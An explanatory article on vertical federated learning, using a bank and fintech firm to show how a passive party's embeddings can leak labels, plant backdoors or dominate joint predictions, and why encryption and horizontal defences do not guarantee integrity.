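# Vertical federated learning: how a passive party's embeddings feed the top model, and how that lets it manipulate predictions

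## The parties, their data and the divided model

Vertical federated learning (VFL) is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold about the same people, without any of them sharing its raw records. It is a form of federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016 for training models across millions of phones while the data stayed on each device. Researchers soon applied the idea to small groups of organisations, as Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) recount in their survey *Vertical Federated Learning*. Because the data is kept apart, no single organisation holds the whole model. One firm makes the decisions, partly using numbers that another firm computes privately. Much of the security research on VFL studies what a dishonest supplier of those numbers could do.

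Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) write in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* that firms keep their databases separate because privacy laws restrict the use of sensitive customer data and because the data are a commercial asset. Their example is a bank that decides on credit card applications with help from a fintech company, which offers financial services through software.

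Suppose, in a slight variation, that the bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has account data on its customers and knows which of them repaid past loans. The fintech firm knows what the same people keep on deposit with it and how often they shop online. Side by side, the two sets of records would form one table (the figures are invented):

| Customer | Monthly income (bank) | Account balance (bank) | Deposit (fintech) | Online purchases a month (fintech) | Loan repaid? (bank) |
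|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 300 | 14 | No |
| 102 | 3,400 | 5,100 | 2,000 | 3 | Yes |
| 103 | 2,100 | 800 | 4,500 | 2 | Yes |
| 104 | 5,200 | 400 | 0 | 22 | No |

### Splitting by columns and splitting by rows

The table is split vertically, by column, so the bank and the fintech firm hold different facts about the same customers. A horizontal split would divide it by row. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two regional banks. In this table, each bank would have all the columns, one for customers 101 and 102 and the other for customers 103 and 104.

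How the data is split determines what each party holds after training. In a conventional horizontal system, according to Liu and colleagues, the parties exchange model parameters, and each finishes with a copy of the whole model that it can use alone. In a vertical system they exchange intermediate results and each keeps only its own piece of the model, so they must work together again for every prediction. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) explain in *ADI* why this matters for security. Participants in a horizontal system don't rely on each other during prediction, so they can't interfere with each other's predictions at that stage, whereas the bank in the vertical system does rely on the fintech firm.

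Vertical partners also tend to come from different industries. Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik (2022) point out in their literature review, *Vertical Federated Learning*, that companies seldom want to build models with their competitors. A horizontal split often requires this, but an airline and a car rental agency, one of the review's examples of a vertical pair, have less to fear from each other.

### Who runs which part

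The bank is the *active party*. It sets the task and holds the labels, the known outcomes the model learns from. The fintech firm is a *passive party*. It supplies features, the data in its columns, but has neither the labels nor the part of the model that produces the decision.

In most recent research the model is a neural network, a chain of numerical layers whose weights training adjusts. VFL cuts this chain. Each party runs a *bottom model* on its own columns, which turns a customer's row into a list of numbers, the *embedding*. The fintech firm sends its embedding to the bank. The bank joins it end to end with the embedding from its own bottom model and feeds the result into the *top model*, which returns the prediction. With *x* for a party's features on one customer, *B* for a bottom model and *T* for the top model:

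prediction = *T*( *B*_bank(*x*_bank) ⊕ *B*_fintech(*x*_fintech) )

The symbol ⊕ means joining the embeddings end to end. If each of the two embeddings has sixteen numbers, the top model receives thirty-two, and the fintech firm's embedding always takes up the same sixteen positions.

People cannot read an embedding, and *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an asymmetry of information. The active party knows the task and the labels but never sees the passive party's raw data. The passive party knows its own data but need not learn what the model predicts, or even how many classes (possible answers) there are. A fintech firm that works with a bank may well guess that the task involves credit, but the bank does not tell it which customers defaulted.

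The active party may have no features and contribute only the labels and the top model. Some systems add a coordinator, a third party that all the others trust. Khan and colleagues describe an early framework that relied on a coordinator to compute the training error and generate encryption keys, and later two-party designs that did not use one. The coordinator's place in the system affects who learns the prediction. In the setting of Luo and colleagues, only the active party receives it, whereas the coordinator that Pang and colleagues describe holds the top model and returns the joint result to both participants.

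Papers use different names for the parties and models. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) calls the active party the "primary party" and passive parties "secondary parties". *Data Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "task party" and "data parties", and *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses "active client" and "passive clients". The meanings of "guest" and "host" vary between papers, so these terms need particular care. The guest holds the labels in the review by Khan and colleagues, but the host holds them in *VFLens* (2022), a paper on a visual tool for building these models. Bottom models are also called "local models", and the top model the "global model" or "global module".

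### From negotiation to prediction

Zhao and colleagues divide a system's life into negotiation, training and inference (the use of the finished model on new cases). During negotiation, the bank defines the task, collects its labels and recruits the fintech firm. The two agree on payment and the technical design, and the fintech firm commits to taking part in inference as well as training.

Training cannot start until the firms have found their common customers and put the rows in the same order. The usual tool is private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that identifies the records both sides hold and reveals nothing about the rest. If the bank has customers 101 to 104 and the fintech firm has 102 to 107, both learn that they share 102, 103 and 104, and the bank learns nothing about 105 to 107. Each firm does learn that the shared customers also use the other firm, a disclosure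 Wu and colleagues treat as inherent in VFL.

Real data seldom line up this neatly. Wu and colleagues took WikiDBs, a corpus of 100,000 databases extracted from Wikidata, treated each database as a party and compared pairs from random samples of 1,000. Among the pairs that could in principle collaborate, only 0.2% matched in full and 3.5% matched in part. Another 70.9% had related columns but no identical records, and the remaining 25.4% had no columns in common. A bank and a fintech firm that both store their customers' phone numbers should do far better, because a full match here requires both parties to hold exactly the same set of records, and many of the databases describe things such as houses or products that carry no customer number. The two firms would still have to leave out every customer they don't share, along with all the labels the bank holds for those customers.

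Joint training then runs in rounds. The bank picks a batch of matched customers and sends their identifiers to the fintech firm, which returns one embedding per customer. The bank computes predictions, compares them with the labels and adjusts the top model. It then sends back a gradient for each embedding, a list of numbers that shows how to change the embedding to reduce the error. The fintech firm uses the gradients to adjust its bottom model, and the bank adjusts its own bottom model in the same way.

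At inference, the bank sends the fintech firm a new applicant's identifier. The fintech firm looks up the person's data, computes the embedding and returns it. The bank needs this embedding because the top model was trained on all thirty-two numbers, and the bank has neither the data nor the bottom model to produce the fintech firm's sixteen. This also makes it hard for the bank to drop a partner it has come to distrust. According to Zhao and colleagues, excluding one party typically means rebuilding the entire system from scratch.

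The label holder can reduce its dependence on the other party. In the scheme that *VFLens* describes, it also trains a separate model on its own features and labels, uses this model's predictions when it is confident, and calls the other party only for the remaining cases. This saves a good deal of traffic when there are many cases, but the bank still depends on the other party for doubtful applications, where it most needs help.

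After training, the fintech firm holds a piece of a model that predicts nothing by itself, but it still has work to do for every application, so payment per query suits it. Luo and colleagues describe a pay-per-use arrangement in which the active party may pay according to the importance of the features supplied. Pang and colleagues describe rewards that depend on how much a participant's data mattered to each joint prediction. The second rule gives a supplier a financial reason to make its own contribution look large. It is harder to establish how many real contracts follow either rule. Han and colleagues argue that businesses still lack effective and secure tools for valuing suppliers' data, and that this holds back the use of VFL.

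### Trained top models and fixed sums

A bank can also combine the parties' outputs without training a top model. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, each party multiplies its features by weights and adds them up to a single number, *z*. The active party then sums the parties' numbers and applies a fixed function that turns any total into a probability:

probability of repayment = σ( *z*_bank + *z*_fintech ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

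If the bank's part is 1.2 and the fintech firm's is −0.4, the total is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. If the fintech firm's part were −2.0 instead, the total would be −0.8 and the probability about 0.31. Training changes only the local weights, and the two parts are always added, so a given number from the fintech firm shifts the total by the same amount whatever the bank's data look like.

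A trained top model comes with no such guarantee. It might learn to count frequent online shopping heavily against an applicant with a low balance and hardly at all against one with a high balance. This flexibility is useful because the model can capture combinations of facts that a sum of separate scores would miss, but it also means that nobody can read off in advance how far one party's embedding can move the result.

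Liu and colleagues call the trainable design splitVFL and the fixed one aggVFL; Li, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in another survey, call them split and non-split VFL. "Split" refers to split learning, in which a neural network is cut at some layer and different parties run the pieces. VFL with a trainable top model is split learning with several bottom models in parallel, and many papers call it SplitNN. In the fixed design, the cut comes after the last trainable layer, so the top model is just a formula.

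Tree-based systems such as *SecureBoost* (2019) instead distribute the branching questions of a decision tree among the parties, and the active party routes each case from one party's question to the next.

### Who uses it, and on what scale

WeBank, a Chinese online bank associated with Tencent, is the best-known early user of vertical federated learning. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that the bank built risk models for business customers with an invoice agency. The United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU) report *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion* describes credit models for small businesses that WeBank developed from data in individual invoice centres. The method also suits advertising, because the publisher sees who views an advertisement and the advertiser's side sees who buys. *AdFL* (2026) cites a vertical model from 2023 that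 used real data from an online publisher and an advertising agency to learn conversion rates, the share of people who act on an advertisement.

The most recent first-hand evidence comes from Singapore, where the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a case study of Ant International, a payments company, and a firm that runs an electronic wallet. Ant wanted to predict which customers would redeem a voucher, and the wallet firm held facts that Ant's rewards programme did not collect, such as age and gender. Neither firm would let customer data leave its own systems or reveal the identifiers of customers they shared. They combined federated learning with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, and multi-party computation, in which the parties calculate on fragments that are meaningless on their own. In a 2026 statement from Ant International, IMDA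 says that the trial "resulted in the deployment of PETs in Alipay+", Ant's global payment service. PETs, or privacy-enhancing technologies, are a broad family, so the statement is good evidence that these techniques have reached a commercial product, but weaker evidence that a model with separate bottom and top parts now makes live predictions there.

Beyond such cases, adoption has been modest. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the number of commercial projects had grown significantly, but in 2025 Wu and colleagues, one of whom also works at WeBank, found that very few systems had reached real-world use. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organisations, most of them in healthcare or finance or at firms that build the platforms,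 and found that adoption remained limited. One platform developer had seen few large-scale successes so far and said the main bottlenecks were more organisational and contractual than technical. The interviews covered federated learning between organisations in general, so they give no separate figure for vertical systems.

Pang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most real-world designs had two parties and the largest had four. Two still seems to be the typical number. The Singapore trial had two, and Wu and colleagues call the two-party case the most common in practice, although they take this from the survey by Liu and colleagues and did not count deployments themselves. The maximum of four is less certain because neither the survey nor the newer work includes a census that could confirm or refute it. Larger groups are harder to form because all the parties must have customers in common,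 and Ye and colleagues note that shared records become scarce as the number of parties grows.

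## What passes between the parties, and what each message exposes

After the bank and the fintech firm have matched their customers, they communicate almost entirely through three kinds of message: the embeddings the fintech firm sends during training, the gradients the bank returns, and the embedding the fintech firm sends for each new applicant. A dishonest fintech firm has to act through these messages, and the bank has little else to examine when it looks for dishonesty.

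### The forward and backward passes

The *forward pass* is the calculation, already described, that leads from the data to a prediction. In the earlier notation, with hᵢ for the embedding of party *i*, it has two steps:

hᵢ = Bᵢ(xᵢ)

p = T( h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ … )

Here p is the predicted probability of repayment. In training, the bank knows the outcome y, which is 1 if the customer repaid and 0 if not. So it can calculate the loss ℓ, a number that grows as p moves away from y.

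In the *backward pass*, the parties work out how to change their weights so that the loss falls. For the weights θᵢ of party *i*'s bottom model, the chain rule of calculus splits the answer into two factors:

∂ℓ/∂θᵢ = ∂ℓ/∂hᵢ × ∂hᵢ/∂θᵢ

The first factor is the rate at which the loss changes with the embedding. This is the gradient that the bank sends back, and only the bank can calculate it because it depends on the label and the top model. The second factor is the rate at which the embedding changes with the bottom model's weights, which only party *i* can calculate because it requires the party's own features and bottom model. Party *i* multiplies the two factors, sums the results over all the customers in the batch, and moves its weights a small step in the opposite direction.

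Because of this division, the bank can't confirm that the fintech firm used the gradient as intended, and the fintech firm can't confirm that the gradient came from real labels.

### One customer, worked by hand

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the top model multiplies every number in the embeddings by a weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function σ to the total.

| Party | Embedding | Top-model weights | Contribution to the total |
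|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | (−1, 1) | (2, −1) | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Fintech firm | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The total is −2, so p = σ(−2) = 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.119. A bank that approves loans when p is above 0.5 would refuse an applicant with these numbers.

The usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for a customer who repaid and −ln(1 − p) for one who didn't. Here the loss is 2.13 in the first case, where the model is badly wrong, and 0.13 in the second, where it is nearly right. For either label, the slope of the loss with respect to the total works out at p − y. The bank multiplies this by the fintech firm's two weights, because they determine how far each number in the embedding moves the total. The gradient it returns is:

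- if the customer repaid (y = 1): (0.119 − 1) × (1, 1) = −0.881 (1, 1)
- if the customer did not repay (y = 0): (0.119 − 0) × (1, 1) = 0.119 (1, 1)

Each party moves against its gradient, so a gradient of −0.881 (1, 1) leads the fintech firm to raise both numbers. A step of half the gradient would move the embedding to roughly (0.94, 0.94) and raise the probability to 0.246. With the other label, the step would move the embedding to (0.44, 0.44) and lower the probability to 0.107. In practice the firm can't move one embedding in isolation, because it changes the weights of its bottom model, which also shifts the embeddings of similar customers.

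### The embedding sent in training

The protocol fixes when the fintech firm sends an embedding and how many numbers it contains, but the firm alone decides what those numbers are. It can alter its data, alter its bottom model, or ignore both and write the embedding itself. In most of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the passive party has this freedom. They point out that writing the embedding directly also avoids the natural limits of raw data, such as the permitted brightness of a pixel. The bank never sees the firm's customer records, so it can't check them for impossible values such as an age of 300.

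These numbers also help train the top model. The bank adjusts the two weights that apply to the fintech firm's embedding according to (p − y) × h. In the example, this is −0.881 × (0.5, 0.5), or about (−0.44, −0.44), for a customer who repaid. If the firm had sent (0, 0), those two weights would not have changed. The firm therefore influences the part of the top model that will later process its embeddings. An attacker can use this influence to plant a backdoor, which links a trigger to a class the attacker chooses.

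The malicious passive party in *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) has no access to the labels, the loss function, the top model or the other parties' features. Someone poisoning an ordinary training set can add a trigger to some records and relabel them to suit the attack, but a passive party must work with the labels the bank already has, so it first needs some idea of which customers have which label.

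The bank can check embeddings more easily during training than at prediction time, because it already knows the outcomes. It can inspect, store and alter every embedding before the top model uses it, and it can test on held-back customers whether the fintech firm's contribution improves the predictions. This test would soon show that a firm sending random numbers was useless, but it is far weaker against a firm that sends good embeddings for nearly everyone. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports one experiment in which records with the trigger made up less than 1% of the training and test data, and notes that this makes the backdoor difficult to find with a validation set.

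The bank could repeat the calculation if it had the fintech firm's data and bottom model, but the arrangement exists to keep that data private, and handing over even the bottom model alone would put the data at risk. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues, explains that an active party with a copy of the bottom model can reconstruct a customer's features by searching for the input that would produce the result it observed. Reconstruction is harder without the model. The survey cites a proof that exact recovery from the basic messages is impossible if the attacker has no prior knowledge of the data. It also cites an attack that recovered yes-or-no features from the embeddings of a single-layer bottom model.

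The bank needs to know what the fintech firm did with its data, but the privacy rules that made the partnership possible prevent the bank from checking. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict the "privacy-auditing contradiction".

### The gradient received

A passive party learns more from the gradient than from anything else it handles. In the worked example, the gradient's sign alone reveals the label, because only customers who repaid produce negative numbers. With a top model of several layers, the sign usually no longer reveals the label (*Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning*, 2022), but gradients for customers with the same label are still similar. In yes-or-no tasks, both the length and the direction of the gradient can separate the two groups, according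 to *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021).

Hiding the gradient does not fully protect the labels, because training gradually separates the embeddings of the two label classes, and the passive party can look for clusters in its own output. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024) reports this effect in a language model trained to classify sentiment, and concludes that gradients and embeddings need different protection. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack on embeddings that recovered labels even when the active party had protected its gradients.

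The fintech firm can't change the gradient that the bank calculated, but no one else sees how the firm uses it. The firm can ignore the gradient, enlarge it or apply it to a different customer. The Liu and Kang survey describes a passive party that replaces the normal training procedure with a malicious one to make the joint model rely more on its bottom model than on the other parties'. The bank would see the effects only through later embeddings, and if these contributed more and more to the prediction, it might well think the firm was a good supplier.

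The bank writes this message, so it can try to limit what the message reveals by adding noise, rounding the numbers or setting the smallest ones to zero. These measures make labels harder to recover but usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and a careless choice achieves little. For example, rounding −0.881 and 0.119 to −1 and 1 would hide the size of the error but leave the label as easy to recover as before.

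A dishonest bank can also use the gradient to attack the fintech firm. Pang and colleagues cite work in which attackers modified gradients during training to extract private data. The fintech firm has no labels to check a gradient against, so it has to trust the bank's gradients much as the bank has to trust its embeddings.

### The embedding sent at inference

When the bank requests an embedding, the fintech firm learns that a particular person has applied for a loan. The firm receives no gradient in return, and it receives the decision only if the system returns the joint result to all parties. Otherwise, it may still learn of an approval by seeing the loan arrive, if the applicant keeps a deposit with the firm.

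At inference, a false embedding from the fintech firm affects the decision directly, whereas in training it can only act through many small changes to the weights. Pang and colleagues found that some inputs can determine the result almost regardless of the bank's data. The firm can also be selective, sending honest embeddings for thousands of applicants and a false one for a single applicant it wants to help.

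Huang and colleagues tested an attacker that behaves honestly during training. At inference, it alters both its data and its bottom model so that its embeddings stay close to the honest ones but cause wrong predictions. Across four datasets, each with its features split between two parties, accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 percentage points when the attacker tampered with every record. On credit card fraud data, it fell from 97.97% to 48.64%, about the same as random guessing.

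The attacker in these tests had labels for 10% of the training records, which it was assumed to have inferred from the training messages. A passive party that could not infer labels would find the attack harder. Good behavior during training does not guarantee that a party will send honest embeddings afterward.

The bank now has more difficulty checking the embedding because it has no label to compare with the prediction. It can still check the embedding's length, the range of its numbers and its resemblance to earlier embeddings. It will take months or years to learn whether an accepted applicant repays, and it will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An attack that causes wrongful refusals may therefore not show up in the repayment records.

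Any check that the bank makes before each decision also has to be quick. Huang and colleagues give the example of a bank that must approve or decline a card payment while the customer waits, sometimes during a shopping festival when requests come in bursts.

In the design that Huang and colleagues use, a coordinator joins the embeddings and forwards the result to the active party. The coordinator has no more access to the fintech firm's data than the bank has, so it is no better able to check whether the firm's embedding is right.

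### Why horizontal defences do not carry over

Researchers have built many defences against dishonest participants in horizontal federated learning. Huang and colleagues note that most defences against attacks on federated training are designed for this setting and cannot be applied to vertical federated learning, because the training procedures and architectures differ too much.

Suppose three regional banks train copies of the same model and propose changes of 0.9, 1.1 and 9.0 to the same weight. The average is 3.67, far from what two of the banks proposed, but the median is 1.1, so a server that takes the median limits the third bank's influence. The server could also cap the size of any single change, which reduced backdoor attacks in a study of horizontal federated learning cited by Liu, Zou and colleagues. Both defenses work because the banks are proposing changes to the same weights.

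An average of the bank's and the fintech firm's embeddings would have no meaning, because the first number in one has nothing to do with the first number in the other. In the worked example, (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) can be averaged to (−0.25, 0.75) only because the example is so small that both embeddings have two numbers. A system with two parties also has no majority to side with.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the active party may be able to defend itself by looking for inconsistencies between the embeddings, because it alone receives all of them. Each passive party sees only its own. But embeddings from honest parties can also conflict. Customer 103 in the invented table at the start had only 800 in the bank but 4,500 on deposit with the fintech firm, and repaid the loan. If the bank distrusted every embedding that conflicted with its own data, it would discard much of the information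 it pays the fintech firm to provide about customers like this.

A second difference is that the attacker still takes part once the model is in use. In a horizontal system, where each participant has its own copy of the model, an attacker who has planted a backdoor must get the trigger into another participant's input. The passive party in a vertical system supplies part of every input, so it can add the trigger itself, as Zhao and colleagues point out. It may not need a backdoor at all, as the well-behaved attacker in the tests by Huang and colleagues showed, and a defence that operates only during training does not stop such an attacker.

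The bank also cannot easily remove a party it suspects. A server in horizontal federated learning can leave out one participant's changes and use the rest, because each set of changes covers the whole model. The bank would generally have to rebuild its system. In the worked example, it could instead fill the fintech firm's two places with zeros, which would make the total −3 and the probability 0.047. But the bank trained its own two weights to work with the fintech firm's contribution, so it has no good reason to rely on what they produce alone.

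For this reason, Zhao and colleagues prefer defences that undo the effect of an attack to those that only detect it. Detection alone is of limited use to a bank that must still give the applicant an answer. The bank can stop and reclaim its fees, as Huang and colleagues envisage, but every application must then wait or go through another model.

### Privacy and integrity

Many vertical systems use encryption, which provides *privacy*, or control over who can read a message. But the attacks above are mostly failures of *integrity*, which requires a message to be what the protocol calls for, in this case the output of the agreed bottom model on the customer's real data.

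The survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues sorts systems into levels according to how much they conceal:

| Level of protection | What the parties can still read |
|---|---|
| Basic | Every embedding and gradient that they exchange |
| Standard | The gradients of their own bottom models, added up over a batch of customers |
| Enhanced | Their finished models, but nothing from the training process |
| Strict | Only the final predictions |

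Each successive level improves privacy but requires more computation. Even the standard level is less private than it looks, since Liu, Zou and colleagues recovered most labels from the batch totals alone. But none of the levels guarantees a truthful embedding, which matters more to the bank.

In the worked example, homomorphic encryption would not stop the fintech firm from manipulating the prediction. The firm can encrypt its embedding, and the bank can apply the weights without reading the numbers. If the firm encrypts (0.5, 0.5), the total is still −2 once someone with the key decrypts it. If it encrypts (2, 2), the same steps give a total of 1 and a probability of 0.731, and the application is approved. The encryption works correctly in both cases, but it leaves the bank slightly worse off than it would be without encryption, because the bank can no longer see that the numbers in the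 embedding are unusually large.

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested a backdoor in a setting where the parties exchanged encrypted messages that the attacker could not read but could match to records. For records with the trigger, the attacker substituted the encrypted gradient of a record from its target class. This required a few examples known to belong to that class, ten in the experiments. In some runs, the model assigned more than 90% of the records with the trigger to the target class, while accuracy on the main task remained high.

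That result comes from a simpler system than the bank's. The parties' outputs went into a fixed function instead of a trained top model, and the experiments used standard research datasets, most of them images cut in half. A trained top model might respond differently, but the underlying weakness does not depend on this. According to the Liu and Kang survey, cryptographic defences are generally ineffective against backdoors because they preserve the results of the calculation, including whatever the attacker has contributed.

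Stronger cryptography can narrow the gap. Most of the schemes in the survey assume honest-but-curious parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should. A few are designed for malicious parties and use methods such as SPDZ, a form of multi-party computation that detects when a party departs from the agreed calculation. Even with these methods, each party still chooses the data it puts in.

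The same limit applies in horizontal learning. *EIFL* (2026), a scheme for systems with an untrusted server, treats integrity as a separate property with its own proof. Participants can verify that the server's result is the exact sum of the gradients from everyone still taking part, and a dishonest server has only a negligible chance of passing off a false sum. But if a participant submitted a false gradient, the server would add it correctly and the check would succeed.

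### False data, false computation and honest faults

How much a technical check helps the bank depends on where the embedding went wrong. Suppose the fintech firm's database shows a deposit of 3,000 for customer 104, who has no deposit there, perhaps because an employee changed the entry or the customer deceived the firm. The firm then runs the agreed bottom model properly and sends the bank an embedding correctly computed from false data. Repeating the calculation would give the same embedding, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

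The audit that Huang and colleagues propose includes a check that compares a hash of the data in use with the hash of the stored version. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The check would catch a firm that altered the deposit just before answering the bank, but not a deposit that was already false when the firm stored it. Detecting that requires comparing the database with outside evidence, such as payment records or an audit of the firm's books.

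Even if the database correctly shows no deposit, the fintech firm could run an altered bottom model or make up the embedding. A technical check is most promising in this case, because the agreed model and the stored data determine what the embedding should be, apart from small rounding differences. The bank can't repeat the calculation without seeing the data, but trusted hardware could repeat it on the bank's behalf.

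Huang and colleagues compare the bottom model in use with the version that passed its performance tests before deployment, and they assume that the fintech firm was honest during training. If the firm had planted a backdoor during training, the approved version would contain it and the fingerprints would still match. During training, there is no fixed version to compare with, because the bottom model changes in every round and only the fintech firm sees how it changes.

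The remaining case is an honest fault, such as a software update at the fintech firm that shifts its customer list by one row, so that a request for customer 102 returns the embedding of customer 103. The embedding's values are within the normal range because they describe a real person, and the bottom model has worked correctly. A malicious firm that swapped the two customers would send the same message. A lost message could also be either a fault or an attack. The Liu and Kang survey includes a passive party's missing output in its list of attacks, and describes it as a simulation of an unstable network.

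A wrong embedding affects the applicant the same way whether it came from malice or from a bad update, but the bank needs to know which, because a fault calls for a repair and an attack may call for ending the contract and rebuilding the model. The bank can't tell from a single message, though it might from a pattern of errors. A shifted customer list would produce errors in both directions, helping some applicants and harming others. Errors that kept turning refusals into approvals for a connected group of people would be much harder to explain as an accident.

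## One party's input fixing the joint prediction

In the worked example, the fintech firm can turn a refusal into an approval by raising its contribution to the total from 1 to 4. Its contribution then outweighs the bank's −3, and the predicted probability of repayment rises from 0.119 to 0.731, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

Whether the firm can do this for every applicant depends on how far the bank's contribution can vary. Suppose it always lies between −3 and 3. If the fintech firm contributes more than 3, the total is always positive, and the bank approves every application no matter how bad its own records look.

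The bank can prevent this by limiting each number in the firm's embedding to between −1 and 1. Each number has a weight of 1, so together they can add at most 2 to the total. This applicant's total is then at most −1, which gives a probability of at most 0.269, so the bank still refuses the application.

### The dominance condition

Let *a* be the bank's contribution, which lies between a_min and a_max, and let *c* be the fintech firm's. The bank approves when the total is above *t*, which is 0 in the example. The firm's contribution settles every case in one of two situations:

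- the bank approves everyone if c > t − a_min
- the bank refuses everyone if c < t − a_max

If the bank restricts each number in the embedding to between −r and r, the largest contribution the firm can make is

c_max = r × ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where the w's are the top model's weights for that embedding. Two weights of 1 and a limit of 1 give 2, less than the 3 the firm would need. Sixteen weights of 1 with the same limit give 16. A limit that looks strict for each number can therefore be useless for a long embedding, and a tighter one discards information about honest customers whose numbers fall outside it.

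A firm that can't determine the outcome for every applicant may still determine it for most. If it contributes 2, it secures approval for every applicant for whom the bank contributes more than −2. If the bank's contributions are spread evenly between −3 and 3, that is 83% of applicants.

These formulas work because the example's top model has one layer. With several layers, the effect of the firm's embedding can depend on the bank's, so the firm has no single contribution to compare with a limit. The firm's chosen embedding h* then fixes the prediction if T(h_bank ⊕ h*) gives the same class for every embedding h_bank that the bank's bottom model can produce. Researchers can't check this by adding up weights, so they test it on samples of data.

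### Adversarial dominating inputs

Pang and colleagues call an input that meets such a condition an *adversarial dominating input* (ADI). They define it in two ways. The first looks at the model's score, such as the probability of repayment. With the attacker's input x* held fixed, an ADI keeps the variance of the score below a small number ε as the other party's data change:

Var( f(x*, x_bank) ) ≤ ε

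The second definition, which they use in their experiments, depends only on the predicted class. They pair the attacker's input with each of the other party's test records and measure the share of pairs for which the model returns the class the attacker wants. The input is an ADI if this share is at least 95% or, in a stricter version, 99%.

The two definitions can disagree. The following table applies both to the worked example, with the bank's contributions again spread evenly between −3 and 3:

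| Fintech firm's contribution | Range of probabilities | Share of applications approved | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 to 0.982 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.269 to 0.993 | 83% | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.731 to 0.999 | 100% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.9991 to 0.999998 | 100% | 0.00000005 |

The firm's contribution must reach 2.7 to pass the 95% class threshold and 2.94 to pass the 99% threshold. A contribution of 4 passes both, but the bank's data still move the probability noticeably. This matters if the bank uses the probability to set the interest rate as well as to decide whether to lend. At 10, the bank's data have almost no effect on the interest rate or the lending decision.

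An ADI resembles an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. They differ in how many of the other party's records they work with. Suppose the bank's data contribute −1.5 for one applicant and the fintech firm's contribute 1. Altering the firm's input so that it contributes 1.6 turns the refusal into an approval. The altered input is an adversarial example for this applicant but not an ADI, because with another applicant, for whom the bank's part is −3, the total is −1.4 and the bank still refuses.

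A *universal adversarial perturbation* is a single alteration that causes errors when added to many different images. Even when it fools a vertical system, the result can still depend on the other party's half of the image. Pang and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by splitting each image down the middle and giving the attacker the left half. The universal perturbations fooled the model about 90% of the time, but none of the altered left halves reached the 95% dominance threshold, and only 0.21% reached 90%. With a method designed to produce ADIs, 33.9% of the left halves passed the 95% threshold.

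Across six datasets, ADIs controlled the result for an average of 82.39% of the other party's records, against 42.29% for ordinary adversarial examples and 42.70% for random inputs. The low figure for adversarial examples is unsurprising, because the simple method that produced them targets one pairing at a time. The random inputs are the more informative comparison, because on one dataset, Credit (a table of credit card clients), 52.7% of them passed the 95% threshold without any optimisation.

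### When an honest input dominates

Suppose the fintech firm knows that an applicant is using a stolen identity. It runs the agreed bottom model on its true data, and the embedding contributes −5 to the total. The total then can't rise above −2, whatever the bank's records contain, so the bank refuses the application. The refusal is correct, and the bank pays the firm to supply this kind of fact. The embedding still meets the 99% threshold, because neither definition depends on whether the input is true.

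Some honest inputs dominate the joint prediction. Pang and colleagues found that 25.0% of unaltered records on Credit passed the 95% threshold and 2.10% passed the 99% threshold. The average record on Credit gave the same answer with 82.40% of the other party's records, so the 95% threshold was fairly easy to reach. On the other datasets where they applied that threshold, the share of honest records that passed ranged from zero to 2.63%.

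The share of honest inputs that dominate also rises when one party holds much more of the useful information. When the 28 pixel columns of each MNIST image were split evenly between two parties, fewer than 1% of either party's honest inputs dominated. When the first party held 19 columns and the second held 9, 72.40% of the first party's honest inputs dominated. The model still classified 97.62% of test images correctly, so nearly all of those dominating inputs must have led to the correct digit.

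Pang and colleagues suggest separating real ADIs from false alarms by checking whether the other party's data had a negligible effect on the result. That would help on Credit, where many records may pass the ADI test only because the model gives the same answer most of the time. But the check would still flag the firm that reported the stolen identity, since the bank's data had a negligible effect there too. To tell this firm from an attacker, the bank would have to know whether the embedding was correct for that customer, which dominance doesn't indicate.

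The dominance test also pairs one person's fintech record with thousands of other people's bank records, and some of these combinations may never occur. A very large deposit at the fintech firm might override every bank record in the test, including those of people with no income, although hardly anyone with no income has such a deposit. A high dominance score therefore shows the bank how much power an input would have, but is weaker evidence of how often that input would change a real decision.

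### What the existence proof establishes

Pang and colleagues prove that ADIs exist in two kinds of system, vertical logistic regression and a simple split network. For logistic regression, let *s* be the attacker's fixed contribution and *b* the other party's, which varies from person to person. The score is σ(s + b), and the slope of the sigmoid is σ′ = σ(1 − σ). If *m* is the average score over the other party's data, the variance works out as

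Var = m(1 − m) − average of σ′(s + b)

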